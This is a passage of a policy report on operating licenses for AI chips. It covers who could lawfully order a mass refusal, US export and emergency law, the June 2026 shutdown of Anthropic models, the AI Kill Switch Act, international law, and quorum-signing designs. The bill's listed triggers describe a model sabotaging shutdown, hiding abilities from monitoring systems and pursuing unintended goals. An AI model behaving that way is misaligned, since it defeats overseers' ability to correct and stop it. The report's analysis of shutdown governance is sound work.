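To make escape harder, they propose that each bloc could design and build the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since each would have a reason to make them as strong as it could. They would not do the same for the processor that checks the licenses, because a bloc might hide a flaw there and use it to restrict its rival's chips in unexpected ways. Instead, they suggest two processors in series, one from each bloc, with the chip locking if their outputs disagree.

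The blocs would also have unequal stakes, because the leader would lose more than three times as many chips as the laggard in a mutual shutdown. A laggard that cared mainly about the gap might welcome that, which would give it bargaining power but also give the leader a reason never to accept the arrangement. The power to refuse to renew each other's licenses would probably stabilize relations only between blocs that depended on AI to a similar degree, could inspect each other's chips and had few chips outside the scheme. The United States and China do not meet the last two conditions today, and without those conditions the bloc that escaped the arrangement first would benefit most.

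### What could lower the risk of escalation?

Advance notice would reduce misunderstandings. If the issuer announced a refusal to renew licenses a week ahead and gave a reason, the target would not have to guess why its chips had stopped. But the target would also have a week to finish urgent work, prepare retaliation or hide chips from inspectors. Advance notice therefore suits a sanction or a planned pause better than a response to a dangerous incident. In an emergency, the issuer could announce the refusal as it began, which would remove most of the ambiguity without giving the target extra time.

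The sender could let licenses expire in stages, starting with the largest training clusters and leaving chips used for ordinary business until last, and wait for a response between stages. This would give both governments several chances to settle before the damage becomes severe. It would also give the target time to adapt, which is why Hufbauer advises imposing sanctions at full strength. A sender worried mainly about war should probably accept the weaker pressure that results from staging.

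Stating the conditions for restoring licenses would help with the commitment problem, particularly if a neutral party could check whether the target had met them. Saying that renewals will resume when a named data center closes is more useful than demanding responsible behavior. The sender could go further by signing licenses in advance and leaving them with a third country, which would release them once the target complied. This would work for Petrie's basic firmware licenses, but not for designs in which the chip must generate a new random number before the sender can sign a license.

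The sender could also make a promise credible by issuing long licenses as part of a settlement. An issuer can't recall a valid license from an owner who keeps the chip offline, so a year's supply would protect the target for a year if the sender changed its mind. During that year, the sender would also be unable to stop those chips in an emergency.

Exemptions could keep a target's leaders from feeling that the whole country was under attack. Aarne and Petrie suggest that more advanced chips might always allow any computation in a small, poorly connected cluster, and might permanently allow uses that authorities had approved, such as running a model already known to be safe. A hospital could then keep running an approved model even if relations collapsed. A guarantee built into the chip would reassure a target more than a list of exemptions that the issuer could cancel. However, the issuer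 could not withdraw the guarantee if someone found a dangerous use for an approved model.

Direct communication takes little effort and has few drawbacks. An issuer whose systems had failed could tell the target's government at once and offer evidence of the fault. It could also publish a signed statement that it had refused no licenses. The target might suspect a lie in a crisis, so the two governments would need to test the arrangement beforehand.

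### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China took a first step toward such communication during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. They agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

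The agreement left important details open. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's team had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security, but the White House fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Stan also quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance."

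On November 10 Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each country to alert the other to serious incidents. He expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue and hoped the two sides would compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

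Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day new US limits on China's access to advanced chips took effect. Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reported that Bessent said afterward the two had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). No public report appears to confirm that the November round of the AI dialogue took place or that the incident channel is operating.

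Even a working channel might not cover a refusal of operating licenses. Bessent described alerts about a country's own AI models, but chips could stop because of a trade decision, a fault at a private company or a cyberattack. Different officials would handle each of these, and the target's government might need an answer within a day. If the two countries adopted operating licenses, they would have to agree to report the issuer's failures and connect the issuer's engineers to the people answering the alerts.

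## Who could legitimately order a mass refusal?

A government or company can have the legal power to stop renewing operating licenses without having the legitimate authority to do so. Its order is legitimate if the people it affects, including those who dislike it, have good reason to accept its authority. No law appears to deal specifically with operating licenses for AI chips, so anyone ordering a mass refusal would have to adapt an existing power or obtain a new one.

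| Who gives the order | Legal basis | What it could order | Who could review it | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chipmaker | Its contracts with buyers | Refusals for its own chips | Courts and competition regulators | Its managers answer to shareholders and its home government |
| The US government | Export and emergency-powers laws | Refusals by American issuers, mainly for foreign chips | US courts, within narrow limits | It would judge disputes in which it has a stake |
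| A coalition of supplier states | Each member's own export laws | Refusals by issuers under its members' control | Each member's courts | It leaves out the states it would act against |
| The UN Security Council | Article 41 of the UN Charter | Refusals by issuers in every UN member state | No court with clear power to overturn it | Any of five states can veto |
| A new treaty body | The treaty that creates it | Whatever its members have agreed | A tribunal, if the treaty provides one | It does not exist and could not bind non-members |

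### A chipmaker or a group of supplier states

A chipmaker that signed its own licenses could act fastest, because it wouldn't need anyone's permission to stop renewing them. But if it had promised in its contracts to renew for as long as buyers kept to the terms, buyers could sue for damages or ask a court to order renewals. If the contracts let it refuse for any reason, buyers would have a weaker case, though competition regulators might still act against a dominant supplier.

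The larger objection is that a chipmaker's managers have no duty to the hospitals and governments that would lose their chips. They might delay a stop to protect sales, or order one too readily to hurt a competitor. Their home government could also overrule them, much as European law and American threats determined what Swift did.

Supplier states could coordinate their orders without a treaty. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies did this through CoCom, an informal committee that agreed which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and left each government to enforce the list under its own law. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could form a similar group for operating licenses, since their companies supply most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Buyers would have no vote, but they would have some protection because a member could object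 to a refusal that served only another member's trade interests.

### Could US export law stop chips already sold?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers exports, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's use or user. A lawful foreign owner that keeps using the same chips for the same purpose has made no transfer, so ECRA gives the government no obvious power over those chips.

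ECRA also covers "technology," which includes information necessary for the use of an item. An operating license, a signed file that a chip needs in order to run, fits this description well, and a chipmaker that emailed one from California to Shenzhen would be exporting it. BIS took a similar view in a December 2024 rule, where it stated that its controls cover software keys that unlock particular hardware or renew the right to use it. BIS could therefore require an export license for every operating license bound for a certain country and deny every application.

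Smuggled chips are an easier case. A rule called General Prohibition 10 bars companies from using or servicing illegally exported items, according to Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025). A chipmaker that knowingly renewed a smuggled chip's license would probably be servicing it, so the law may already require a refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also claims some control over chips that reached their first owner lawfully. Its guidance treats a change of use or user as a transfer that may need permission if the new user will train AI models for Chinese companies in ways that could support weapons or military intelligence.

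ECRA would leave a large gap in an emergency, because an American chipmaker that sends a license to an American data center generally isn't exporting anything. The government could use the act to stop chips in China or France, but not most of the chips in Virginia.

Owners would also find an ECRA order hard to challenge. The U.S. Code exempts actions under the act from the ordinary rules on public notice and the usual route to judicial review. A court could still hear a claim that officials had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers.

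### What do emergency powers add?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most US sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, the president may regulate or prohibit many dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. These dealings include "use" of the property, so IEEPA covers chips that have already been sold more directly than ECRA does. The president could address the order to the American company that signed the licenses.

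In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not allow the president to impose tariffs. Six justices agreed that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. They said the act's other verbs grant separate powers, such as blocking imports or prohibiting transactions. A ban on signing licenses for a sanctioned country's chips looks much more like a use of those powers than like a tariff, so this part of the ruling probably does not prevent it.

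Three of the six, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts doubt that Congress meant to hand over a power of vast economic importance unless it did so clearly. Roberts saw no exception for emergency laws, but this part of his opinion lacked a majority, so it does not bind lower courts. The doctrine would matter most if a president used IEEPA to stop chips worldwide, which no president has done. Many of those chips would belong to American companies and involve no foreign interest, so the act's wording would not cover them.

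Roberts also pointed out that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A refusal that began as a short emergency measure could therefore last for years.

Both laws are best suited to sanctioning a foreign state and least suited to responding to a domestic AI incident, even though a domestic incident would give a government the strongest reason to act quickly.

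### The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The United States has already used export law to shut down AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

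The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. No independent body decided who was right. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

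The form of the order was not new. BIS often sends private "is informed" letters telling a company that certain sales now need an export license. But earlier letters usually concerned particular customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this order's breadth unprecedented.

Lawyers also disputed whether the government had the power it used. Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible but thought it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful, because a user receives only the model's answers, not the underlying technology. It also noted that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country.

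An order to withhold operating licenses would avoid much of this dispute, since the chip's owner does receive the file, but the procedural weaknesses would remain. One department acted by private letter, on facts the company contested, and the order affected American users whom it did not name.

One of those users, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce had lifted the controls by July 1 without explaining them, as Zafar reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the suit's main arguments.

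Courts sometimes reject national-security measures against AI companies. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. In August, a federal judge found the Pentagon's actions against the company "illegal and baseless," according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give the government a clearer shutdown power. Lieu's office complained in its announcement that the Commerce Department had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" in June (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

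The draft text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make the largest AI companies keep the ability to stop their models, cut off users and report serious incidents within 15 days. It applies to systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, if the operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act once the department had determined that one of these had happened outside testing:

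- a model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended conduct by a model killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a model hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The response would have to be proportionate, and the secretary would have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence first. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

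The bill sets out triggers, consultation, a report to Congress and a route to court, none of which the June letter had. But its orders go to companies that operate models, not to chipmakers, and would not authorize a mass refusal of operating licenses. The bill also excludes testing, which is a serious gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

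In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What could chip owners claim?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A chip owner could argue that refusing to renew a license is such a taking because the chip is worthless without one. When a government restricts property without seizing it, courts usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the purpose of the restriction. They have generally rejected such claims over assets frozen by sanctions. An owner whose contract warned that renewals might stop in an emergency would have an especially weak claim.

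Compensation for a short stop might still be affordable. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. If it has a useful life of four years, 90 days without a license would waste about 6 percent of that life, worth roughly $1,900. Compensating the owners of a million such chips would cost $1.9 billion, not counting lost business. A promise to pay would be fairer to innocent owners and would discourage officials from ordering a refusal lightly.

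Owners may do better by challenging the procedure. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. In an emergency, a court would probably let the government hold the hearing after the chips had stopped. A foreign hospital with no property or presence in the United States usually could not bring a constitutional claim, so it would have to rely on its contract or help from its own government.

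### When would a refusal break international law?

Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act by one state against another, such as withdrawing voluntary aid. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it. If no such obligation required a state to renew another country's licenses, a mass refusal would normally be lawful under this principle.

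A duty to renew could come from a pause treaty that guaranteed licenses for permitted work, or from a trade or investment treaty. In the *Nicaragua* case, the United States lost on its trade embargo because the embargo violated a 1956 friendship treaty with Nicaragua.

A state can sometimes justify breaking such a duty as a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act taken in response to another state's breach of international law. The main rules are in Articles 49 to 54 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding customary law.

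Suppose country A has promised in a pause treaty to renew country B's licenses for permitted work, then discovers that B's government is secretly training a forbidden model. B's breach is the prior wrong that Article 49 requires. A may refuse renewals to make B comply, but not to punish it, and A may not break its promises to countries that have done nothing wrong. If a private company had secretly trained the model, A would also have to show that B had failed in a duty of its own, such as a promise to police its companies.

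Under Article 52, A must call on B to comply, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate. If A needs to act urgently to protect its rights, it may skip the notice and the offer, but it must still call on B to comply. Long licenses would make notice easy to give, since most chips would keep running while the two governments talked.

Article 51 requires the response to be proportionate to the injury. The International Court of Justice applied a similar test in 1997, when it ruled that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately by diverting most of the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. Refusing licenses for a million chips because of a hidden cluster of 10,000 might look excessive too. A could reply that the hidden model threatened everyone, but refusing only the licenses of B's largest data centers would be easier to defend.

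Countermeasures must also be as reversible as possible and end when the other state complies. Refusing licenses is largely reversible, since stopped chips can restart. But the harm to a patient whose hospital lost its AI systems may be permanent, and Article 50 forbids countermeasures that violate fundamental human rights.

These rules fit a sanction less well if the state imposing it is not the victim. If B invades a third country, A has suffered no direct injury, and Article 54 deliberately leaves open whether A may take countermeasures on the victim's behalf. Lawyers still debate this question in the case of Russia's frozen central bank reserves.

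The rules fit an AI incident worst of all, since most of the states losing their chips would have done nothing wrong. The issuer's government would have to plead necessity instead. Under Article 25, it must show that refusal was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and that refusal did not seriously damage an equally essential interest of the states affected. It could hardly show that refusal was the only way if it could have suspended a cloud account.

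Trade law gives governments more discretion. The World Trade Organization restricts export bans, but Article XXI of its main agreement on goods lets a member protect its essential security interests in wartime "or other emergency in international relations." In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a panel decided that it could judge for itself whether such an emergency existed, and found that one did. A refusal during an armed conflict would probably qualify for this exception, but one meant to win customers for a domestic chip industry should not.

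### Why is the Security Council both strong and weak?

The UN Security Council could give the broadest order. It would first have to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 of the UN Charter would then let it require all member states to take measures short of force, including cutting economic relations and communications. The article's list of measures is open-ended, so the Council could require states to refuse operating licenses. A binding decision would override a treaty duty to renew them.

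A UN Security Council decision to order a mass refusal needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, could therefore each block a refusal aimed at itself. The Council might act against a smaller country, or against a danger that frightened all five permanent members. Ending the refusal could then be just as hard. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council imposed sanctions with no end date, and most lasted until 2003 because any permanent member could veto lifting them.

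If the UN Security Council had to approve every renewal, rather than any refusal, each permanent member could stop all the licensed chips in the world with a single veto. The legal default would therefore matter as much as the number of votes required.

People sanctioned by the UN Security Council have had little recourse. In the 2008 *Kadi* case, the European Union's highest court struck down an EU freeze on one man's assets because he had no fair chance to challenge the evidence against him. The EU had imposed the freeze to carry out a UN listing, and the court could cancel only the EU's measure, not the Security Council's decision.

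### What would make an order legitimate?

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose standards for judging whether an international institution has the right to make rules. It should have the continuing consent of democratic states, commit no serious injustices, provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and follow its own procedures and stated goals. It should also give outsiders enough information to check its work and challenge it.

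Buchanan and Keohane wrote about lasting institutions rather than single decisions, so the table applies their standards by analogy. The table assumes that a treaty body orders the pause, an issuer acts alone in the incident, and one state orders the sanction.

| Standard | Pause under a treaty | Emergency response | Unilateral sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Members agree beforehand and can leave | Missing, unless states approved the power earlier | The target objects, and other states have no say |
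| No serious injustice | Depends on protecting essential services | Same, with less time to arrange it | Harms people who may have no control over their government |
| Benefit not otherwise available | Assurance that rivals have stopped | Large if faster measures fail, otherwise small | Doubtful, since most past sanctions failed |
| Integrity | Members can compare each refusal with the treaty | At risk if the refusal outlasts the danger | At risk if the sender changes its demands |
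| Openness to challenge | Members can inspect the evidence | Evidence may be secret or incomplete | The sender controls the evidence |

Consent is a strong basis for a pause because each government accepts the restriction before knowing which country will break it, and gets the others' restraint in return. A state that imposes a sanction alone writes the demand, decides whether the target has met it, and keeps its own chips running. Even if the demand is just, the target has little reason to accept that state as a judge. Support from many other states would strengthen the sanctioning state's position, particularly against a government that had invaded its neighbor.

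Buying a licensed chip is a much weaker form of consent than signing a treaty. A hospital may accept the license terms because no other supplier has a comparable chip, and it probably can't negotiate them. Small countries could face similar pressure to sign a pause treaty if that were the only way to get licenses.

Buchanan and Keohane's emphasis on democracies also fits the politics of AI awkwardly. They give moral weight to the consent of democratic states because those governments can speak for their people. By that standard, China's consent would add little legitimacy to a pause, although a pause could not work without it.

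If stopping chips within a day could save thousands of lives, an issuer that waited for a vote would be putting procedure ahead of those lives. States could reduce this conflict by agreeing in advance who may act and on what evidence. Without such an agreement, someone might still be justified in acting, but would have a duty to explain the decision afterward. Buchanan and Keohane made a similar proposal in a 2004 article on preventive war. Under their proposal, states that used force to prevent an attack would submit their evidence to an impartial body afterward and face penalties if their claims proved false.

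An issuer following this approach would open its records, accept an outside judgment and compensate owners if it was wrong. The Commerce Department's June order would fall well short of this, because the department lifted it without a public explanation.

Urgency is also a weaker reason to act without approval when licenses last longer. With 90-day licenses, the issuer could make the refusal provisional, as described earlier, and spend the first week seeking approval while more than 90 percent of chips kept running. With one-day licenses, every chip would stop before a council of governments could meet, so the case for agreeing on the rules beforehand is much stronger.

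### How does the nuclear agency divide its authority?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, separates finding a violation from punishing it. Under Article XII of its statute, inspectors report a suspected breach to the director general, who passes the report to a board of 35 member states. If the board finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

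If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the board can cut off the agency's assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment. If the board recommends it, the agency's full membership can also suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote under Article XIX. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that every state must apply.

A chip-licensing agency could divide authority the same way, so that no single official could both make the accusation and switch off the chips. Inspectors would establish the facts, a board of member states would decide whether to stop renewing the violator's licenses, and the Security Council would handle any wider punishment.

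A licensing board would have far more power than the IAEA's board. When the IAEA's board halted 22 aid projects in Iran in March 2007, Iran's own enrichment plants kept running. If a licensing board took the equivalent step, it could stop most of a country's AI industry without a Security Council vote. Governments would therefore have reason to demand stronger checks on a licensing board's decisions than the IAEA has.

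The nuclear procedure is also slow. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February, but the Council imposed sanctions only in December 2006. When the board reported Syria in 2011, the Council took no action. In the 15 months between the finding on Iran and the sanctions, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish the 290-day training run described earlier and more than half of another.

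## How could the power to refuse be shared and limited?

Even if governments agreed on who may order a mass refusal, they would still have to trust whoever held the signing key. They could instead give separate keys to several approvers, such as governments or groups of governments, and build chips that accept a license only if a required number of approvers, called a quorum, have signed it. A low quorum prevents a few hostile approvers from cutting off chip owners, but it also lets a few approvers break an agreed pause by signing licenses, which a higher quorum would prevent.

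### How does quorum signing work?

Petrie originally suggested requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds, as a defense against theft. If one regulator could sign licenses alone, anyone who stole its key could sign valid ones too.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a short program for the check a chip would make. The program covers firmware updates, but the same steps would work for licenses. The chip stores a public key for each of n approvers, and when a license arrives it goes through the attached signatures:

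1. It ignores any signature from someone who is not on the list of approvers.
2. It ignores a second signature from the same approver.
3. It checks each remaining signature against that approver's public key.
4. It accepts the license once it has counted k valid signatures.

If a license needs signatures from k of n approvers, any n − k + 1 of them can stop renewal by refusing, because only k − 1 are left to sign. The table shows the results for five approvers. In the last column, each approver is assumed to be unavailable 5 percent of the time, independently of the others.

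| Signatures needed (k) | Refusals that stop renewal | Stolen keys needed to forge a license | Chance that a renewal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 22.6% |

When all five must sign, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 22.6 percent. When three must sign, renewal fails only if at least three are missing:

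10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0012

If five approvers are each independently unavailable 5% of the time, a renewal that needs only one signature would fail with probability 0.05<sup>5</sup>. With weekly renewals, requiring all five signatures would lead to about 12 failures a year, and requiring three would lead to about one every 17 years. A failed renewal would stop chips only if the missing approvers stayed away until the current licenses ran out.

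No one has tried this on AI chips. Ansari reports that no prototype exists for requiring several parties to approve a training run, and that nobody has settled who would choose the signatories or what should happen if a signatory does not respond.

### Why does no quorum suit everyone?

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license could require a signature from only one of several major states. Chips would then stop only if all of those states refused to sign, which protects owners very well. But during a pause, one government could secretly sign licenses for its own data centers and keep those chips running even if every other government refused.

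If all five must sign, one honest government can hold the others to a pause. But in ordinary times, the same government could stop every chip in the world and demand something in return for its signature.

Suppose that up to s approvers might secretly sign licenses during a pause, and that up to r might refuse in bad faith at other times. The pause holds only if k is greater than s, and chips keep running only if the n − r remaining approvers can reach the quorum. Both conditions hold when:

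s < k ≤ n − r

With five approvers and a quorum of three, the scheme can still work if two approvers secretly sign licenses during a pause, or if two hostile approvers refuse to sign at other times. With three approvers and a quorum of two, it can withstand one of either. With only two approvers, such as the United States and China, it can't protect against both dangers. Either government can break the pause if one signature is enough, and either can shut down the other's chips if both must sign. Adding a third approver that both trusted would allow a quorum of two out of three, but that approver would have the deciding vote in every dispute between them.

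These figures also hold only if approvers decide independently. If three of the five are close allies, a quorum of three lets them renew or refuse licenses as they like. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block decisions alone, and suggest that smaller states could share one seat. They say a state needs n − k votes to block a decision, where n is the total number of votes and k is the quorum, but it needs one more than that. With ten votes and a quorum of seven, a state holding three would leave seven for everyone else, so it would need four.

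### Would approvers fail independently?

The internet's domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, relies on a master signing key that no organization can use alone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers, drawn from separate outside organizations, to activate it. If each officer were independently unavailable 5 percent of the time, fewer than three would be available only about six times in a million.

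In 2020 the pandemic threatened to keep all the officers away from their key signing ceremonies at once. They live around the world by design, and each ceremony normally produces three months of signatures, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. Slides by IANA (2020) called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from such a threat. For the April ceremony, four officers sent their safe-deposit keys to staff who would stand in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The Register (2020) reported that the ceremony would produce nine months of signatures instead of three because nobody knew when the next one could take place.

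Both workarounds made sense for the internet, where the main danger was that the signatures would run out. They would do more harm in a chip-licensing scheme. Staff who held several approvers' keys could renew licenses against those approvers' wishes, and an owner with nine months of licenses could ignore a refusal for nine months.

Even a small risk that approvers fail together outweighs the risk in the table. Suppose a cyberattack or a flaw in shared software disables three of the five approvers at once in 1 percent of renewals. With a quorum of three, the failure rate rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. Approvers could lower this risk by using different software and storing their signing equipment in different places, but they could not make their political decisions independent, and allied governments might all refuse on the same day in a war.

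### Can approvers keep rules current without taking hostages?

Aarne and Petrie examine these problems for more advanced chips that enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on training runs above a compute threshold. Approvers would sign updates to the rules, and a chip would stop working when its rules expired, so the approvers would have much the same power as people who approve simple licenses.

In the basic design, a small group of major powers or blocs must approve every new rule unanimously. This prevents rivals from imposing a rule that singles out one member's chips. But the member most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be, and a larger group would take longer to respond to a new danger.

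Chip owners might avoid a stricter rule by not installing it. Aarne and Petrie would therefore give each set of rules a limited lifetime, perhaps three months, with a clock on the chip to enforce it. If the approvers could not agree on the next set in time, every chip would stop. An approver that minded a shutdown less than the others could use the approaching deadline to extract concessions.

To prevent this, they would let a majority of approvers, or even one, extend the existing rules. If three of five could grant an extension, a single holdout could still block a new rule but could no longer stop the chips. This would also make a pause harder to start. If the approvers introduced it as a new rule, all five would have to sign, and if they tried to let the old rules expire instead, any three could extend them.

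Extensions also create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose all five approvers sign stricter rules after discovering a danger, and one of them then secretly extends the old rules for a hidden data center. If one signature is enough for an extension, the chips there will accept it because they cannot detect that newer rules exist.

Requiring more signatures for an extension is the obvious remedy, but it brings back the hostage problem. If two of three approvers had to sign, any two could withhold an extension and make demands of the third. Chips could also report their current rules and block a return to old ones, although a government could falsely report its hidden chips as lost.

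A third remedy is the secure signing device described earlier, which could also refuse to sign two conflicting sets of rules. But an approver might have a second copy of its key. *Technical Options* notes that proving an approver did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device containing the key, so the other approvers would need to watch the key's creation and every backup.

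### Should every major power have a veto?

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto. Advanced AI could affect everyone and might threaten human survival, so one could reasonably argue that its development should continue only while all the major powers consent. They think this would be most workable if the veto covered chips used for research and development, while chips that served users had their own permanent rules. Separating those uses is difficult, for the reasons given in earlier sections. A government could also use a safety veto to win a trade dispute, and states without a seat would have no say.

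A veto is most dangerous when held by an approver that has already freed its own chips from the mechanism. As in the two-bloc case described earlier, that approver would gain from a shutdown, and it could stop all the others' chips at once by refusing to sign. If three of five approvers could extend the rules, the other four would outvote it.

The others might try to remove such an approver from the list. *Technical Options* allows an update to change who approves later updates, but under unanimity that approver would have to sign the update removing it. Letting any four approvers expel the fifth would fix this, but it would also end the veto in practice, because four governments could expel the fifth whenever they wanted to overrule it.

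### A minimum that nobody can switch off

Designers could limit what a refusal does instead of changing who can refuse. Aarne and Petrie propose a "baseline ruleset" that would apply when a chip's current rules or license expired. They compare it to a bill of rights because it would permanently allow some computing, whatever the approvers decided. This might include any work on a small, poorly connected cluster, along with specific uses that authorities had already approved.

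Governments would accept a shared quorum more easily if chips could still do a lot without a license. A government that lost a vote could keep its hospitals and businesses running, and an approver that refused to sign would have less leverage over others. Petrie and colleagues describe an arrangement in which authorities approve most popular models in advance, so that most chips serving users never need a license. Owners would apply for one only to develop new AI, so a mass refusal would affect little else. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept losing frontier research indefinitely, even if their other uses were guaranteed.

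The hardest part is deciding how much computing the baseline should allow. If it allows too little, owners gain almost nothing from it, and if it allows too much, a refusal can't stop dangerous work. If every chip could always run at 1 percent of its normal speed, that would be too slow for most hospitals, but a million H100s would still provide as much computing as 10,000 at full speed. If they could work together efficiently, they could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 290 days, on the assumptions used earlier.

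The baseline would therefore have to limit the size of clusters as well as their speed. Each chip would have to verify how many others it was connected to and check that the connections leaving the group were too slow for a larger training run. Petrie's simple firmware design can't do this, and even with chips that could, the limit would become less effective as developers got better at training over slow connections.

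A limit that is safe today may also become dangerous later. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the computing needed for a dangerous ability may fall over time. If it halved every year, an ability that took 512 H100s at the start would take only 16 after five years. Approved models have the same problem, because people may discover how to misuse one only after authorities have permanently allowed it.

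Designers could not reliably correct such mistakes. Owners normally have a reason to install updates because their chips need them to keep working. But an owner who wanted to keep using a loophole in the baseline could decline the update and let the license expire. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect a baseline to be very difficult in early versions of the technology and suggest that designers might add it later.

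They also discuss building limits on future rules into the chips. A "ratchet" would let rules become looser but never stricter, so owners would not have to fear new demands, but approvers could not respond to unforeseen dangers. A ban on rules that favor particular states would be more useful, but nobody knows how to define such favoritism precisely enough for a chip to check.

### What could written procedures add?

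The agreement that set up the scheme could also include procedures for how approvers use their power. Chips would not enforce most of these procedures, so they would work only if enough approvers followed them.

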